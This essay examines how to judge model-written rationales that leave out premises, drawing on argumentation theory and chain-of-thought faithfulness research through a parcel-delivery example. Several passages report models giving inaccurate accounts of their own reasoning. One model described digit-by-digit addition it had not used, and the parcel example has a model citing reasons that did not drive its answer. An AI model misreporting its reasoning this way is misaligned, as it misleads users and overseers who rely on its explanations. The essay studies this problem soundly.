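# Judging model-written rationales that leave out premises or steps

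## Two questions a gap in a rationale raises

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out reasons for their answers. Users read these reasons to decide whether to trust an answer, and researchers read them for signs of how the model reached it. Often the reasons given are not enough to establish the conclusion. In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's model when his parcel will arrive and mentions in the same prompt (the text the model receives) that he expects it on Thursday. The model has the dispatch record and writes: "It left on Monday by standard post, so it will arrive by Thursday." The model doesn't state how long standard post takes. Most readers will fill that in from what they know of the post, though a more suspicious reader will notice that Thursday is also the day the customer named.

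A *rationale* is any text a model writes to support its answer, whether before or after giving it. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Some models write one because the user tells them to think step by step, others because their training rewarded it. The parcel sentence is a very short chain of thought, since the reasons come before "Thursday". If the model had written "By Thursday, because it left on Monday by standard post", the same reasons would be a rationale that follows the answer.

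A *gap* is a place where the stated reasons could all be true and the stated conclusion false. The parcel could leave on Monday by standard post and arrive on Friday. A *missing premise* is a statement that would close a gap if added, such as "Standard post takes at most three days" in this case. An *enthymeme* is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on software that picks the unstated part, gives the example of advising someone to take an umbrella because rain is forecast. The advice follows only with an added premise that connects rain with needing an umbrella.

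Aristotle noticed that orators leave out what their hearers can supply. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown for its prize, a speaker need only mention that he won at the Olympics. According to Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, Aristotle regarded such brevity as common in enthymemes but not as part of their definition, and the Stoics were the ones who defined enthymemes as incomplete arguments. Hitchcock also sampled real arguments from scholarly books and from calls to radio talk shows. The conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones. Since people usually leave gaps in their arguments too, a gap in a model's rationale is not a fault on its own.

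### Three kinds of unstated assumption

Much of what a writer leaves unsaid would not close a gap even if stated. In a 1982 paper, the philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished three kinds of implicit assumptions. Helgesson (2002), in *What Is Implicit?*, judges Ennis's account the fullest in the literature.

A *back-up* supports a premise the author stated. For the parcel, "The depot scanned it out on Monday evening" would be a back-up, because it gives a reason to believe the parcel left on Monday.

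A *presupposition* is, roughly, something that must be true for a statement to be either true or false. "It left on Monday" presupposes that there is a parcel. If the shop never packed one, the statement is neither true nor false.

A *gap-filler* joins the stated premises to the conclusion. "Standard post takes at most three days" is the parcel's gap-filler.

Only the gap-filler makes the conclusion follow from what the model wrote. Even if the model had also written out the depot scan and the existence of the parcel, both could be true and the parcel could still come on Friday. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier calls it a serious mistake to equate unstated premises with unstated assumptions, since an argument may require many assumptions that fill no gap in its inferences. A reviewer who asks a model to list everything it took for granted can therefore collect a long list and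 be no closer to knowing whether the conclusion follows.

### The two questions and their four answers

People look for something to fill a gap in an argument for two purposes, which are easily confused. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, distinguishes finding the argument the author intended from finding out whether the stated premises could serve in an acceptable argument for the conclusion, whoever might make it. Ennis had already named the two sorts of assumption. In his 2011 outline, *The Nature of Critical Thinking*, an assumption is "needed" if the reasoning requires it to be at its strongest, and "used" if the arguer in fact worked from it. He treats a claim about a used assumption as a hypothesis that evidence can support or undermine.

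For a model's rationale, the two questions are whether there is an acceptable premise that would make the conclusion follow, and whether the model relied on it. "Acceptable" means true, or well enough supported for a reader to use. The first question is about the postal service, and the second is about what went on in the model when it produced "Thursday". If no acceptable premise exists, the second question is still worth asking, but it has to be widened to whether the model relied on any premise that would close the gap, even a false one.

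| | The model relied on a premise that closes the gap | The model relied on no such premise |
|---|---|---|
| **An acceptable premise exists** (standard post takes at most three days) | *Harmless omission.* The model worked from the three-day limit and did not write it down. | *A good argument the model did not use.* The model copied Thursday from the customer's message. |
| **No acceptable premise exists** (standard post can take five days, and nothing else points to Thursday) | *A bad premise the model did use.* The model worked from a three-day limit that is false. | *No support at all.* The model copied Thursday from the customer's message, and the post gives no ground for it either. |

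The model writes the same sentence in all four cases. The parcel may also arrive on Thursday in all four, since a service that can take five days often takes three, so a correct answer does not show which case it is. The cases differ in how the model will do next time. If it relied on a false three-day limit, the shop can correct it with the right timetable. If it copied the customer's expectation, a timetable may not help, and the model may tell the next customer Tuesday because that is the day they hope for.

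It is less clear what it means to rely on an unwritten premise. Delin, Chittleborough and Delin (1994), in *What is an Assumption?*, propose that even in people an assumption is usually a limit on what the thinker considers, rather than a stored sentence that the thinker consults. Someone who boils an egg assumes that it will not explode, and also that it will not turn into a wombat, but nobody stores an endless list of such sentences. To support this, they report an informal experiment with a puzzle in which people must join nine dots with four straight lines, and most wrongly assume the lines must stay inside the square. After a minute, the experimenter told one group of 15 that a false assumption was holding them back. On average, they took almost exactly as long as a second group of 15 who were told nothing. This is thin evidence, and it shows more about how hard assumptions are to find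 than about what they are. But the proposal also applies to the parcel example, where the model may not store the sentence "standard post takes at most three days" and may simply never consider slower deliveries.

If "rely" is read causally, we don't have to settle this. A model that relied on the three-day limit should answer "Friday" for a parcel that left on Tuesday, whatever day the customer names, while a model that copied the customer's day should change its answer when the customer does. Most real cases will presumably be less clear-cut, with both the limit and the customer's day contributing to the answer "Thursday".

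### Why the text bears on one question more than the other

To answer the first question, a reader needs the stated reasons, the conclusion and some knowledge of the world, but no knowledge of the model. The sentence gives the reasons and the conclusion, and the carrier's timetable gives the other facts needed. Readers may still disagree about which premise to supply, because more than one would close the gap, but they can debate that using the text and the timetable.

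Answering the first question does not answer the second. Govier warns that a reconstructed argument can be clear and cogent without accurately representing the original. In the parcel case, a reader who finds the three-day rule in the timetable has a good argument for Thursday but still can't tell whether the model used it.

A reader who finds a gap in a human author's rationale can ask the author about it. Helgesson holds that an author's explanation of a passage is evidence about what the passage contains, unless it clashes with the rest of the text. But asking a model produces a second rationale, which is open to the same doubt as the first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a case from research by Lindsey and others, who traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model used something like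 a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, alongside features that carried out addition. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

Readers also do poorly when they try to work out from a model's written reasoning which earlier sentences affected later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people reasoning texts that two models had written for simple maths problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants had to choose which one of four earlier sentences would, if removed, make the model write something different at that point. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The test's design may partly explain the low score. In the paper's own illustration, the right choice is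 "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which no one looking for a reason would pick. But this is still a problem for readers, because it means a sentence can affect what a model writes without being a reason for anything. Participants could also see the sentences they were choosing among, whereas a reader has less to go on when a premise is unwritten.

Sometimes the text itself shows that the written steps did not lead to the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when the correct value is 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without comment. The parcel version would be "It left on Monday and standard post takes five days, so it will arrive by Thursday." Even then, the reader learns only that the answer came from somewhere else, and someone has to intervene to find out where. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026)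 makes the general point that a transcript cannot show whether a chain of thought helped cause the answer, so a researcher has to alter the text and see whether the answer changes.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Research on language models treats the second question as one of *faithfulness*, the degree to which a rationale correctly describes what produced the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warned against confusing the two. The parcel sentence is equally plausible in all four cases, but it is faithful, as far as it goes, only where the model worked from a delivery time. It would be faithful there even if the delivery time was false.

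*Completeness* is the degree to which a rationale mentions everything that affected the answer. A rationale is incomplete if the model used the three-day limit but didn't write it down. It is also incomplete if the model copied Thursday from the customer, but in that case it also gives Monday and standard post as reasons when neither affected the answer.

Researchers differ on how incompleteness relates to unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues make completeness one of four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: the written steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must disclose every critical cause (though not every internal computation), and they must be sound reasoning. They relax this last condition where the model itself reasons badly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish incompleteness from unfaithfulness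 because any account of a model's computation in ordinary language must leave things out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* defines completeness more narrowly, as capturing all the information in the prompt that bears on the answer. By that standard, leaving out the customer's Thursday is a serious omission, but leaving out the three-day limit is not an omission, because the model learned the limit in training and the prompt never contained it.

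Whether a rationale comes before or after the answer also affects what kind of faithfulness it can have. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes "explanatory" faithfulness, whether an explanation reflects how the model decided, from "causal" faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. A rationale written after the answer can have only the explanatory kind. Researchers have to measure both kinds indirectly because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the resulting verdicts can vary across tasks and models.

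### The main positions

In the oldest approach, the reader supplies the missing premise under the principle of charity, which says to prefer a reading on which the author reasons well. Hitchcock answers that usually no premise is missing, and that a reader should ask whether an acceptable general rule covers the step from reasons to conclusion. Another approach is to interpret the gap using the beliefs the interpreter ascribes to the author, ranked by which the author would give up first. On a stricter view, the text must state every premise it needs. In hint tests, researchers plant a cue in the prompt, like the customer's Thursday, and check whether the rationale mentions it. They disagree over whether omitting the cue makes a chain of thought unfaithful. Other researchers look for the unwritten step inside the model.

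## Supplying the missing premise charitably

The oldest way to deal with a gap is to fill it before judging the argument. Aristotle's listeners could do this for Doreius because every Greek knew about the crown. When a fact is that familiar, Aristotle says, "the hearer adds it himself" (quoted in Paglieri, 2007, *No More Charity, Please! Enthymematic Parsimony and the Pitfall of Benevolence*). According to Macagno and Damele (2013), the premises behind Aristotle's enthymemes need only be commonly accepted, not certainly true. A customer who has used standard post for years can fill the gap in "It left on Monday by standard post, so it will arrive by Thursday", but one who moved to the country last week lacks the familiarity to do so.

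A reader who rejected every argument with a gap would reject most of the arguments people make. The usual advice is therefore to add whatever makes the argument good before criticising it. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, but they have used the name for several rules with quite different justifications.

### Fairness, understanding and guessing what the author meant

Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, while studying how to tell whom a speaker is talking about. He imagined a man who makes five statements about "Caesar". Four are true of Julius Caesar, and the fifth, that Caesar married Boadicea, is not. Wilson's rule was to choose the person of whom the most statements are true, which here is Julius Caesar. Donald Davidson later extended the idea to whole languages. He argued that an interpreter who knows neither what a speaker believes nor what the speaker's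 words mean cannot start without assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and fit together.

Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that such a rule can credit people with truths they had no way of knowing. In his example, a guest at a party says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only real martini in the garden, out of sight. Under a rule that maximises truth, the guest's remark is about the man in the garden and is true, but he is plainly talking about the man he can see, and is wrong. Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* instead, which says that the interpreter should attribute to the speaker beliefs and desires that are connected to each other and to the world much as our own are. That often means attributing a mistake that anyone would have made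 in the speaker's place.

The two rules can lead to different premises for the parcel. Suppose the prompt contained an old timetable that listed three days for standard post, which now takes up to five. A reader who maximises truth will look for a true premise that leads to Thursday. A reader who follows Grandy will supply the false three-day limit, because anyone who had read that timetable would have believed it. Grandy's reading is probably the better guess here. But his principle assumes that the author thinks as we do. That assumption needs care with models, because the one that added 36 and 59 did so partly by something like a lookup table.

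People who recommend charity towards incomplete arguments may have fairness in mind. Jacquette, in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes*, writes that authors deserve to have their arguments judged as generously as we would want ours to be. This is a good reason for charity between people, but it is much less clear that anyone owes it to a shop's chatbot. The customer who has to stay at home for the parcel also deserves an accurate assessment.

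Davidson argues that we need charity to understand a speaker. We rely on this sort of charity when we take "it" to mean the parcel and "Thursday" to mean the coming Thursday. But his argument is about most of what a speaker believes, so it allows any single inference to be bad. A reader can fully understand the parcel sentence and still think it a poor argument.

Charity can also be a guess about what the author meant. Jacquette thinks this ultimately justifies the principle, which is sound only if authors are more likely to intend good arguments, and to be capable of them, than bad ones. He expects that they are, partly because we seldom examine an argument that hasn't already struck us as intelligent. *Employing and Exploiting the Presumptions of Communication in Argumentation* uses Paul Grice's theory of conversation to explain how we make this guess. In Grice's theory, listeners work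 out what a speaker left unsaid by assuming that he follows shared principles, such as giving as much information as his hearers need and no more.

Only this last justification bears on whether a model relied on an unwritten premise, and it is a factual claim that might hold for one author and not for another. Jacquette's point about selection seems weak for language models, because nearly all their rationales read as intelligent, including the bad ones. Grice's theory describes a speaker who has an argument in mind and shortens it for his audience. Models learned to write from the text of such speakers, so a model could presumably produce the shortened argument without first forming the full one.

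### Many premises close the same gap

A reader who decides to be charitable still has to choose a premise. Here are four candidates for the parcel:

- A bare conditional: "If it left on Monday by standard post, it will arrive by Thursday."
- A rule about standard post: "Standard post takes at most three days."
- A rule about all post: "All post takes at most three days."
- A rule with "usually": "Standard post usually takes at most three days."

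The rule about all post implies the rule about standard post, which implies the bare conditional. A more general premise can be false in more ways. For example, a single parcel that spends a month at sea refutes the rule about all post but not the rule about standard post.

The rule with "usually" is the one most likely to be true of a real postal service, but it doesn't make the argument valid, since this parcel may be one of the slow ones. To make it valid, the reader must also weaken the conclusion to something like "it will probably arrive by Thursday".

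Jacquette allows repairs of this kind. His main example is a mock syllogism from Alexandre Dumas's novel *The Black Tulip*: to despise flowers is to offend God, the offence grows with the beauty of the flower, and the tulip is the most beautiful flower, so whoever despises the tulip offends God beyond measure. The premises support a very great offence but not an immeasurable one. One could add the premise that the most beautiful flower is beautiful beyond measure, but Jacquette finds this close to unintelligible. He prefers to read "beyond measure" as exaggeration and conclude only that despising tulips offends God as much as despising a flower can.

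That is a sensible way to read a comic novel, but in the parcel example the overstatement may be what is wrong with the answer. A customer who is told the parcel "will" come on Thursday arranges to be at home, but might make other plans if told it will "probably" come. A reader who silently changes "will" to "probably" fixes the model's argument by removing its error.

### Why validity after repair proves nothing

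The bare conditional causes the worst trouble, because one can be written for any argument. Jacquette's example is "Roses are red, so violets are blue." The inference is hopeless as it stands, but adding "If roses are red, then violets are blue" makes the conclusion follow. He calls this the *reiteration problem*, because the added premise only repeats the argument in if-then form.

Let P be the stated premises joined together and C the conclusion. C always follows from P and "if P then C", so an instruction to add premises until the argument is valid can never fail. Jacquette quotes Gerald Massey's 1975 complaint that the principle of charity "works too well".

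A reader who looks for the most plausible premise that makes the argument valid will always end up with the bare conditional, "if P then C", as Burke pointed out in 1985. If a premise Q makes the argument valid, then Q and P together guarantee C, so Q by itself guarantees the conditional. The conditional is therefore true whenever Q is true, which means Q cannot be more probable than the conditional.

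Requiring the added premise to be true doesn't help either. In standard logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so "If roses are red, then violets are blue" is true because violets are blue. If the parcel did leave on Monday by standard post, the conditional about the parcel is true exactly when the parcel arrives by Thursday, and the only sure way to check that is to wait. If the parcel does arrive on time, the repaired argument is valid and all its premises are true, even if the model copied "Thursday" from the customer's message.

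So the fact that a rationale is valid once someone has completed it does not count in its favor. Govier sees a wider problem for *deductivism*, the view that every good argument is deductively valid. If readers repair every argument until it is valid, then all arguments are equally good as inferences, and only their premises can be at fault. Stephen Thomas accepts this in a textbook she discusses, where he treats an argument as unsound if every set of premises that would complete it contains a falsehood. Govier replies that there is no end to such sets, so nobody could check them all. Thomas concedes that in practice people try only the reasonable ones, but the difficulty is then to say which sets are reasonable.

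Thomas's policy does help in practice, because it replaces a vague doubt about an inference with a doubt about a definite sentence. A customer can look up whether standard post takes at most three days, which is easier than deciding whether Thursday "follows". The bare conditional doesn't help in this way. Govier would never count it as a missing premise, because it is exactly as hard to assess as the original argument. Adding it doesn't complete the argument either, because the longer argument has its own longer conditional, which would then need adding too, and so on without end.

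Jacquette thinks a ban would go too far, because some authors reason from a conditional and leave it out. If the shop's instructions to the model had included the sentence "If this parcel leaves on Monday by standard post, it will arrive by Thursday", the bare conditional would be the accurate reading. He instead proposes ranking the possible repairs, with plausible premises that do more than reiterate the argument first, plausible reiterations second, and implausible premises last. The reader then works down the list and strikes out any premise that outside evidence shows the author did not hold.

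In the parcel example, this ranks the rule about standard post above the bare conditional as long as a three-day limit is believable. If the timetable gives five days, the rule ranks last and the conditional may be the best repair left. A reader who is left with the conditional, and has no evidence that the model was working from it, should take that as a warning, because no more informative premise would do. The ranking is not mechanical, as Jacquette admits, and critics with different opinions will rank premises differently. In his tulip example, he ranks the premise about immeasurable beauty above the bare conditional even though he finds the conditional more plausible.

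### Argumentation schemes

Douglas Walton's *argumentation schemes* offer another way to limit the choice. A scheme is a common pattern of reasoning that holds unless something defeats it. In the "argument from position to know", the conclusion is that a claim is true because the person asserting it is in a position to know about the subject. A reader who recognises the pattern can see which part the author left out.

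Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, used this idea to build a collection of 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. At least three annotators marked each tweet for an unstated premise or conclusion, and two validators reviewed the results. One tweet argued that vaccines had not been proven to stop infection, since "Birx says it wasn't proven" (Deborah Birx coordinated the White House response to the pandemic). The scheme supplies the missing premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines, a substantive claim that a critic can dispute.

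Pastor and Oostdijk require the annotator to add statements until the conclusion follows by classical logic. One of these statements is the scheme itself, written as a conditional. They know about the reiteration problem and call the entailment requirement "nearly vacuous" by itself. They use it to check that no step is left unstated, and rely on the scheme to limit what the annotator may add.

They require no scheme for tweets in which a single missing link would complete the argument. In one of their examples, the writer of a tweet argues that an injection was "not a classic vaccine" because a woman caught the illness she was vaccinated against. The formula they add is just the conditional from premise to conclusion, but their English version of it is about "someone" who gets sick, which makes it a general rule.

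Schemes also don't fully determine the missing premise. The parcel argument most naturally fits the scheme that applies a general rule to a case. That excludes the bare conditional, but the rule could still be about standard post or all post, and it could include "usually". Hitchcock avoids the choice by adding no premise and asking instead about the general rule that would cover the step.

Even with detailed guidelines, people often disagree about whether anything is missing. Pastor and Oostdijk report agreement of 0.516 on whether a tweet contained an unstated premise or conclusion (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). While the guidelines were still being developed, three volunteers' agreement was 0.018 on the first batch of tweets. It reached 0.454 on the third, after the volunteers had begun writing out each argument as premises and a conclusion and the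 project had defined its topics more narrowly. It then fell to 0.310 on the fourth, which Pastor and Oostdijk attribute mainly to one volunteer's lapses. Political tweets are harder material than parcels, and Pastor and Oostdijk regard some of the disagreement as legitimate. Still, two careful readers of a model's rationale may well disagree about whether it has a gap, before they even consider what would fill it.

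### Parsimony

In *Enthymematic parsimony*, Paglieri and Woods propose replacing the principle of charity with parsimony, the tendency to save effort, as the explanation of how people understand incomplete arguments. On their account, speakers leave premises out to save effort, and listeners fill them in by whatever route takes them the least effort, not as a favour to the speaker.

In practice, the listener supplies the premise that comes to mind most readily, which may not be a good one. Paglieri and Woods (2010), in *Enthymemes*, give the example "All butterflies are short-lived, therefore the *Psittacula krameri* is short-lived." Most people have never heard of *Psittacula krameri*, but they know the pattern of applying a rule about a class to one of its members, so they immediately supply the premise that it is a butterfly. In fact, *Psittacula krameri* is a parrot and is not short-lived.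 The completed argument is valid, but the supplied premise and the conclusion are both false.

I think this supports parsimony as an account of reading. A reader who insisted on making the argument good would have to look for a true link between butterflies and parrots, and would miss the mistake. But a reader of the parcel sentence who supplies the obvious three-day limit, without first asking whether it is true, is well placed to discover that it is false.

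Paglieri and Woods also claim that listeners rarely mistake which argument the speaker meant. They restrict the claim to arguments that anyone who knows the language can complete, such as "Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal." They exclude cases like "It is raining, so Eveline won't be driving to Calgary", where the listener has to know that Eveline is afraid of driving in the rain. The parcel example is also excluded, because knowing English doesn't tell anyone how long deliveries take. The premise that a reader thinks of first depends on their own experience of the post, so to that extent it is evidence about the reader.

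Paglieri accepts that quick completion will sometimes misrepresent the author. He argues that the precautions against this, such as suspending judgement and keeping track of everything the author is committed to, would usually be more trouble than the occasional mistake. That is surely right for a customer with one parcel. But a misreading defeats the purpose for someone who reads thousands of rationales to learn how a model reaches its answers.

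### When the reader's argument replaces the author's

Govier objects that a charitable reader can end up assessing his own argument instead of the author's. In a passage Paglieri quotes, Walton describes this error as a straw man in reverse, in which the critic makes a bad argument look good by getting the author's position wrong. Govier notes that people now call the deliberate version "steelmanning", and that some think it arrogant to presume to know an opponent's best argument better than the opponent does.

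An added premise can also be too harsh on the author. Govier gives the example of the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued that since it would not be shocking to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, the number of children allowed could be lowered until it controlled population growth. A bare conditional linking his premise to his conclusion adds nothing. A more informative premise would be that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. That is far easier to attack than what Hardin wrote, and he may never have accepted it. Someone judging the parcel rationale would make the same mistake by supplying the rule about all post and then refuting the model with a parcel sent by sea.

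Govier still allows some charity. She would have the reader begin with the text and what is known of the author's beliefs, and use charity only to choose among the premises that remain. Others have developed the appeal to an author's beliefs into a separate method. Govier also accepts that the right premise can depend on the reader's purpose. If the purpose is only to find out whether the conclusion is true, she adds, it is hard to see why the author's stated reasons matter, since the reader could investigate the conclusion directly, as the customer could by looking up the parcel's tracking number.

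Her warning that other people may reason in ways that strike us as "implausible, odd, or downright wrong" applies more strongly to language models. A resourceful reader could justify copying the customer's day by assuming that customers who name a day have often seen the carrier's estimate. That may be true, but nothing in the rationale suggests that the model took it into account.

Unstated premises also carry a risk for readers. Pastor and Oostdijk cite Anne Reboul's argument that people believe an implicit message more readily because they have worked it out themselves and see it as their own. They also cite a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006 by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues, in which voters mostly accepted doubtful claims when a slogan implied them but objected at once to pilot versions that stated them openly. If the same holds for model rationales, a customer who supplies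 the three-day limit himself may be less inclined to check it than one who reads it on the screen.

### Software that supplies the premise

Language models now produce missing premises on request. Until recently, finding one took some ingenuity, and a reader who found a good premise could feel that he had discovered something about the argument. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked for two chains of one to three short statements. The "helpful" chain had to lead from the premise to the claim, and the "unhelpful" chain had to lead from the same premise to something neutral towards the claim or contrary to it.

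Other software then tested the chains. A parser turned each sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, and a translator turned the diagram into a logical formula. Another program treated parts of formulas as the same if their meanings were close enough, so that "a tiger is walking" could count as "a tiger is moving", and marked parts that contradicted each other. Finally, a solver checked whether the premises could all be true while the claim was false. If that was impossible, the software reported an entailment.

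Feng and Hunter used two existing datasets. ARCT contains short arguments about debated topics, and ANLI contains pairs of events from a story with a possible explanation in between. Each item includes its correct linking premise. The table gives the share of 250 items in which the software found the expected entailment.

| Added premise | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
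| One generated statement | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two generated statements | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three generated statements | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The generated statements helped much more than the premises that the datasets give as correct, probably more because of how the test works than because of the quality of the premises. The formulas contain only "and" and "not", so the software finds an entailment largely by matching parts of the claim to parts of the premises. DeepSeek had seen the claim and could fit its statements to it, and each extra statement gave the software more to match. The test is also looser than strict logic. With no added premise, it found an entailment in about half of the ANLI items, though the second event in such a story seldom follows from the first.

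The software had some success in telling helpful chains from unhelpful ones. With three statements and the best-scoring settings for each category, its F1 scores for recognising entailments were 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT, and its scores for recognising their absence were 0.75 and 0.72. (F1 combines the share of relevant items a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct; 1 is perfect.) The software can therefore often detect whether a chain reaches the claim, but it does not test whether the statements in the chain are true or whether the person making the argument had them in mind.

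In a second paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) also told DeepSeek whether the premise supported or contradicted the claim, and asked it to explain how. They took 420 pairs of statements from a collection of short argumentative texts, divided equally between support, contradiction and no relation. Without added premises, the software classified at best 42.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. One added premise raised the best result to 51.2%, and four raised it to 55.5%. With more than four, accuracy fell slightly. DeepSeek wrote nothing for the unrelated pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how readily it would have connected unrelated statements, which would have been the most interesting result for the principle of charity.

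One of their examples illustrates Govier's worry. The argument is that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they produce a lot of odour. Asked for a single missing premise, DeepSeek wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is reasonable. Asked for a longer chain, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that the gases pollute the air, that polluted air harms health, and that health hazards show inadequate waste management. The longer chain attributes claims about public health, some of them doubtful, to someone whose only stated reason was the smell.

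If a plausible filler is nearly always available, finding one is only weak evidence that the model relied on it. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often a reader can find a filler when the model relied on an unwritten premise than when it did not. For example, if a search succeeded for 95% of the gaps where the model relied on an unwritten premise and 90% of the gaps where it did not (invented figures), finding a filler should raise a reader's estimate that the model relied on one from 50% to about 51%. Feng and Hunter did not measure these rates, which may be further apart in practice. But a judge model that fills gaps as it reads can have the same problem, because its success in completing a rationale may reflect only its own skill.

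A generated premise is still useful as something to check. If DeepSeek proposes that standard post takes at most three days, the customer can check the timetable to see whether there is a good argument for Thursday. He could also ask for the unhelpful chain, which might begin "Standard post often takes five days" and end with the parcel arriving on Saturday. The model can write either chain just as easily, so he needs the timetable to decide which to believe.

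## Judging the inference without adding a premise

The philosopher David Hitchcock argues in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that a reader who looks for the best missing premise is usually wrong to assume that one is missing. He thinks logicians since Aristotle have mistakenly supposed that a conclusion can follow definitely from its reasons only by logic alone. When they find that most conclusions don't, they credit the author with an unstated premise that would make the conclusion follow.

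Hitchcock (2011) reports in *Inference Claims* that he selected arguments at random from books in a university library and from calls to phone-in shows. So few were logically valid that the traditional view would have to treat more than nine in ten as incomplete and supply what is missing. Hitchcock finds it easier to believe that the standard of validity is wrong. But the figures don't prove this, because Aristotle also expected speakers to leave a lot out.

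Hitchcock's main objection to Aristotle's explanation is that people who reason in this way are not aware of leaving anything out. In *Enthymematic Arguments*, Hitchcock (1985) recalls having directions to a house in a nearby city and thinking it would be easy to find because it was just off the main road. He was not conscious of skipping a premise, and he had no audience to supply one, since he was reasoning for himself.

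This is fairly weak evidence even about people, who can take something for granted without being aware of it, as with the boiled egg that nobody expects to explode. It is no evidence about models, because nobody has a trustworthy report of what a model was or wasn't aware of. But the rest of Hitchcock's view is about what makes a conclusion follow, whoever or whatever wrote the argument, so it doesn't depend on introspection.

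### Material consequence

A conclusion follows *formally* if the argument's logical form guarantees it, whatever the subject. It is a *material consequence* if it follows because of what the argument is about. Hitchcock (2013), in *Material consequence and counter-factuals*, gives the example "There is no life on Mars, since its atmosphere is in a static equilibrium." Adding the premise that the atmosphere would not be in equilibrium if there were life on Mars would make the argument formally valid. On Hitchcock's view, the inference is already good without that premise, as long as no planet with such an atmosphere could have life on it.

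The term comes from Wilfrid Sellars. As Hitchcock reports, Sellars argued that there are material rules of inference as well as formal ones, and that they determine what descriptive words mean. The philosopher Robert Brandom later developed the idea. A material inference can be good because of what its words mean, as in "Yesterday was Sunday, so today is Monday", or because of human physiology, as in "Socrates is human, so he is mortal".

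Stephen Toulmin similarly distinguished the *data* on which someone bases a claim from the *warrant* that permits the step from the data to the claim. He pointed out that most warrants are about the subject being discussed. In the parcel example, the data is the dispatch on Monday by standard post, and the warrant is some rule about how fast standard post travels. The sentence still has a gap, but Hitchcock would say the gap doesn't need to be filled if the rule is a good one.

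### From one argument to a general rule

To find the rule, Hitchcock constructs what he calls a *covering generalisation*:

1. Form a conditional from the reasons to the conclusion: "If the parcel left on Monday by standard post, then the parcel will arrive by Thursday."
2. Find the content expressions that occur more than once. (A content expression is a word or phrase that one could swap for a single meaningful word without spoiling the grammar.) At least one must occur in both the reasons and the conclusion. Here it is "the parcel".
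3. Replace each of them with a variable: "If x left on Monday by standard post, then x will arrive by Thursday."
4. Read the result as true of every x and put it into ordinary English: "Whatever leaves on a Monday by standard post arrives by Thursday."

The change from "Monday" to "a Monday" relies on a second repeated element, the week, which is implicit in both halves of the sentence. Hitchcock allows for implicit elements like this. "It is cold, so I should put on my coat" repeats no substantive words, but both halves are about the present.

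"Monday" and "Thursday" each occur only once, so they stay as they are. The result is therefore narrower than "Standard post takes at most three days", which would also have to be true of a parcel that leaves on Friday and spends the weekend in a depot. The customer needs only the rule for Mondays, because his parcel left on a Monday.

The method also works if the model states the rule but leaves out a fact. Suppose it writes, "Everything that left on Monday by standard post will arrive by Thursday, so your parcel will arrive by Thursday." The repeated expression is "will arrive by Thursday", and the generalisation is that the customer's parcel has every property shared by everything that left on Monday by standard post. One such property is having left on Monday by standard post, so if the generalisation is true, the parcel left on Monday by standard post. Conversely, if the parcel left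 on Monday by standard post, it has every property that all those things share. The generalisation is therefore equivalent to the fact that the model left out.

Requiring a shared expression rules out arguments such as "Mars is a planet, because trees grow." It also excludes the bare conditional, which has no variable and so is not a covering generalisation.

### Testing the rule

The generalisation must first be acceptable, which for a factual claim normally means true. Hitchcock uses "acceptable" because some people hesitate to call claims about what anyone ought to do true or false.

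The rule must also be more than trivially true. Hitchcock gives the example "Mars is a star with no mass, so Mars is a planet." The rule that all stars with no mass are planets is true only because there are no such stars. If the carrier never collected on Mondays, the rule about Monday's parcels would be trivially true for the same reason.

The hardest requirement is that the generalisation must hold for cases that have not occurred. An example that fails it is the argument "Napoleon ruled France and went into exile on Elba, so he was short." If Napoleon was short, then every ruler of France exiled to Elba was short. This generalisation has one true case, so it isn't empty, and plenty of people are not short. But if Jacques Chirac had gone into exile on Elba, he would not have become short. Nobody can know that the generalisation is true without already knowing Napoleon's height, so the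 argument is useless to anyone who doesn't know it.

By contrast, "President Obama lives in the White House, so he lives in Washington" passed the test in 2013, when Hitchcock used it as an example, because if Mitt Romney had lived in the White House, he too would have lived in Washington. The rule that anyone who lives in the White House lives in Washington is not a law of nature, since the White House could have been built elsewhere, but an inference about the present only needs a rule that holds now.

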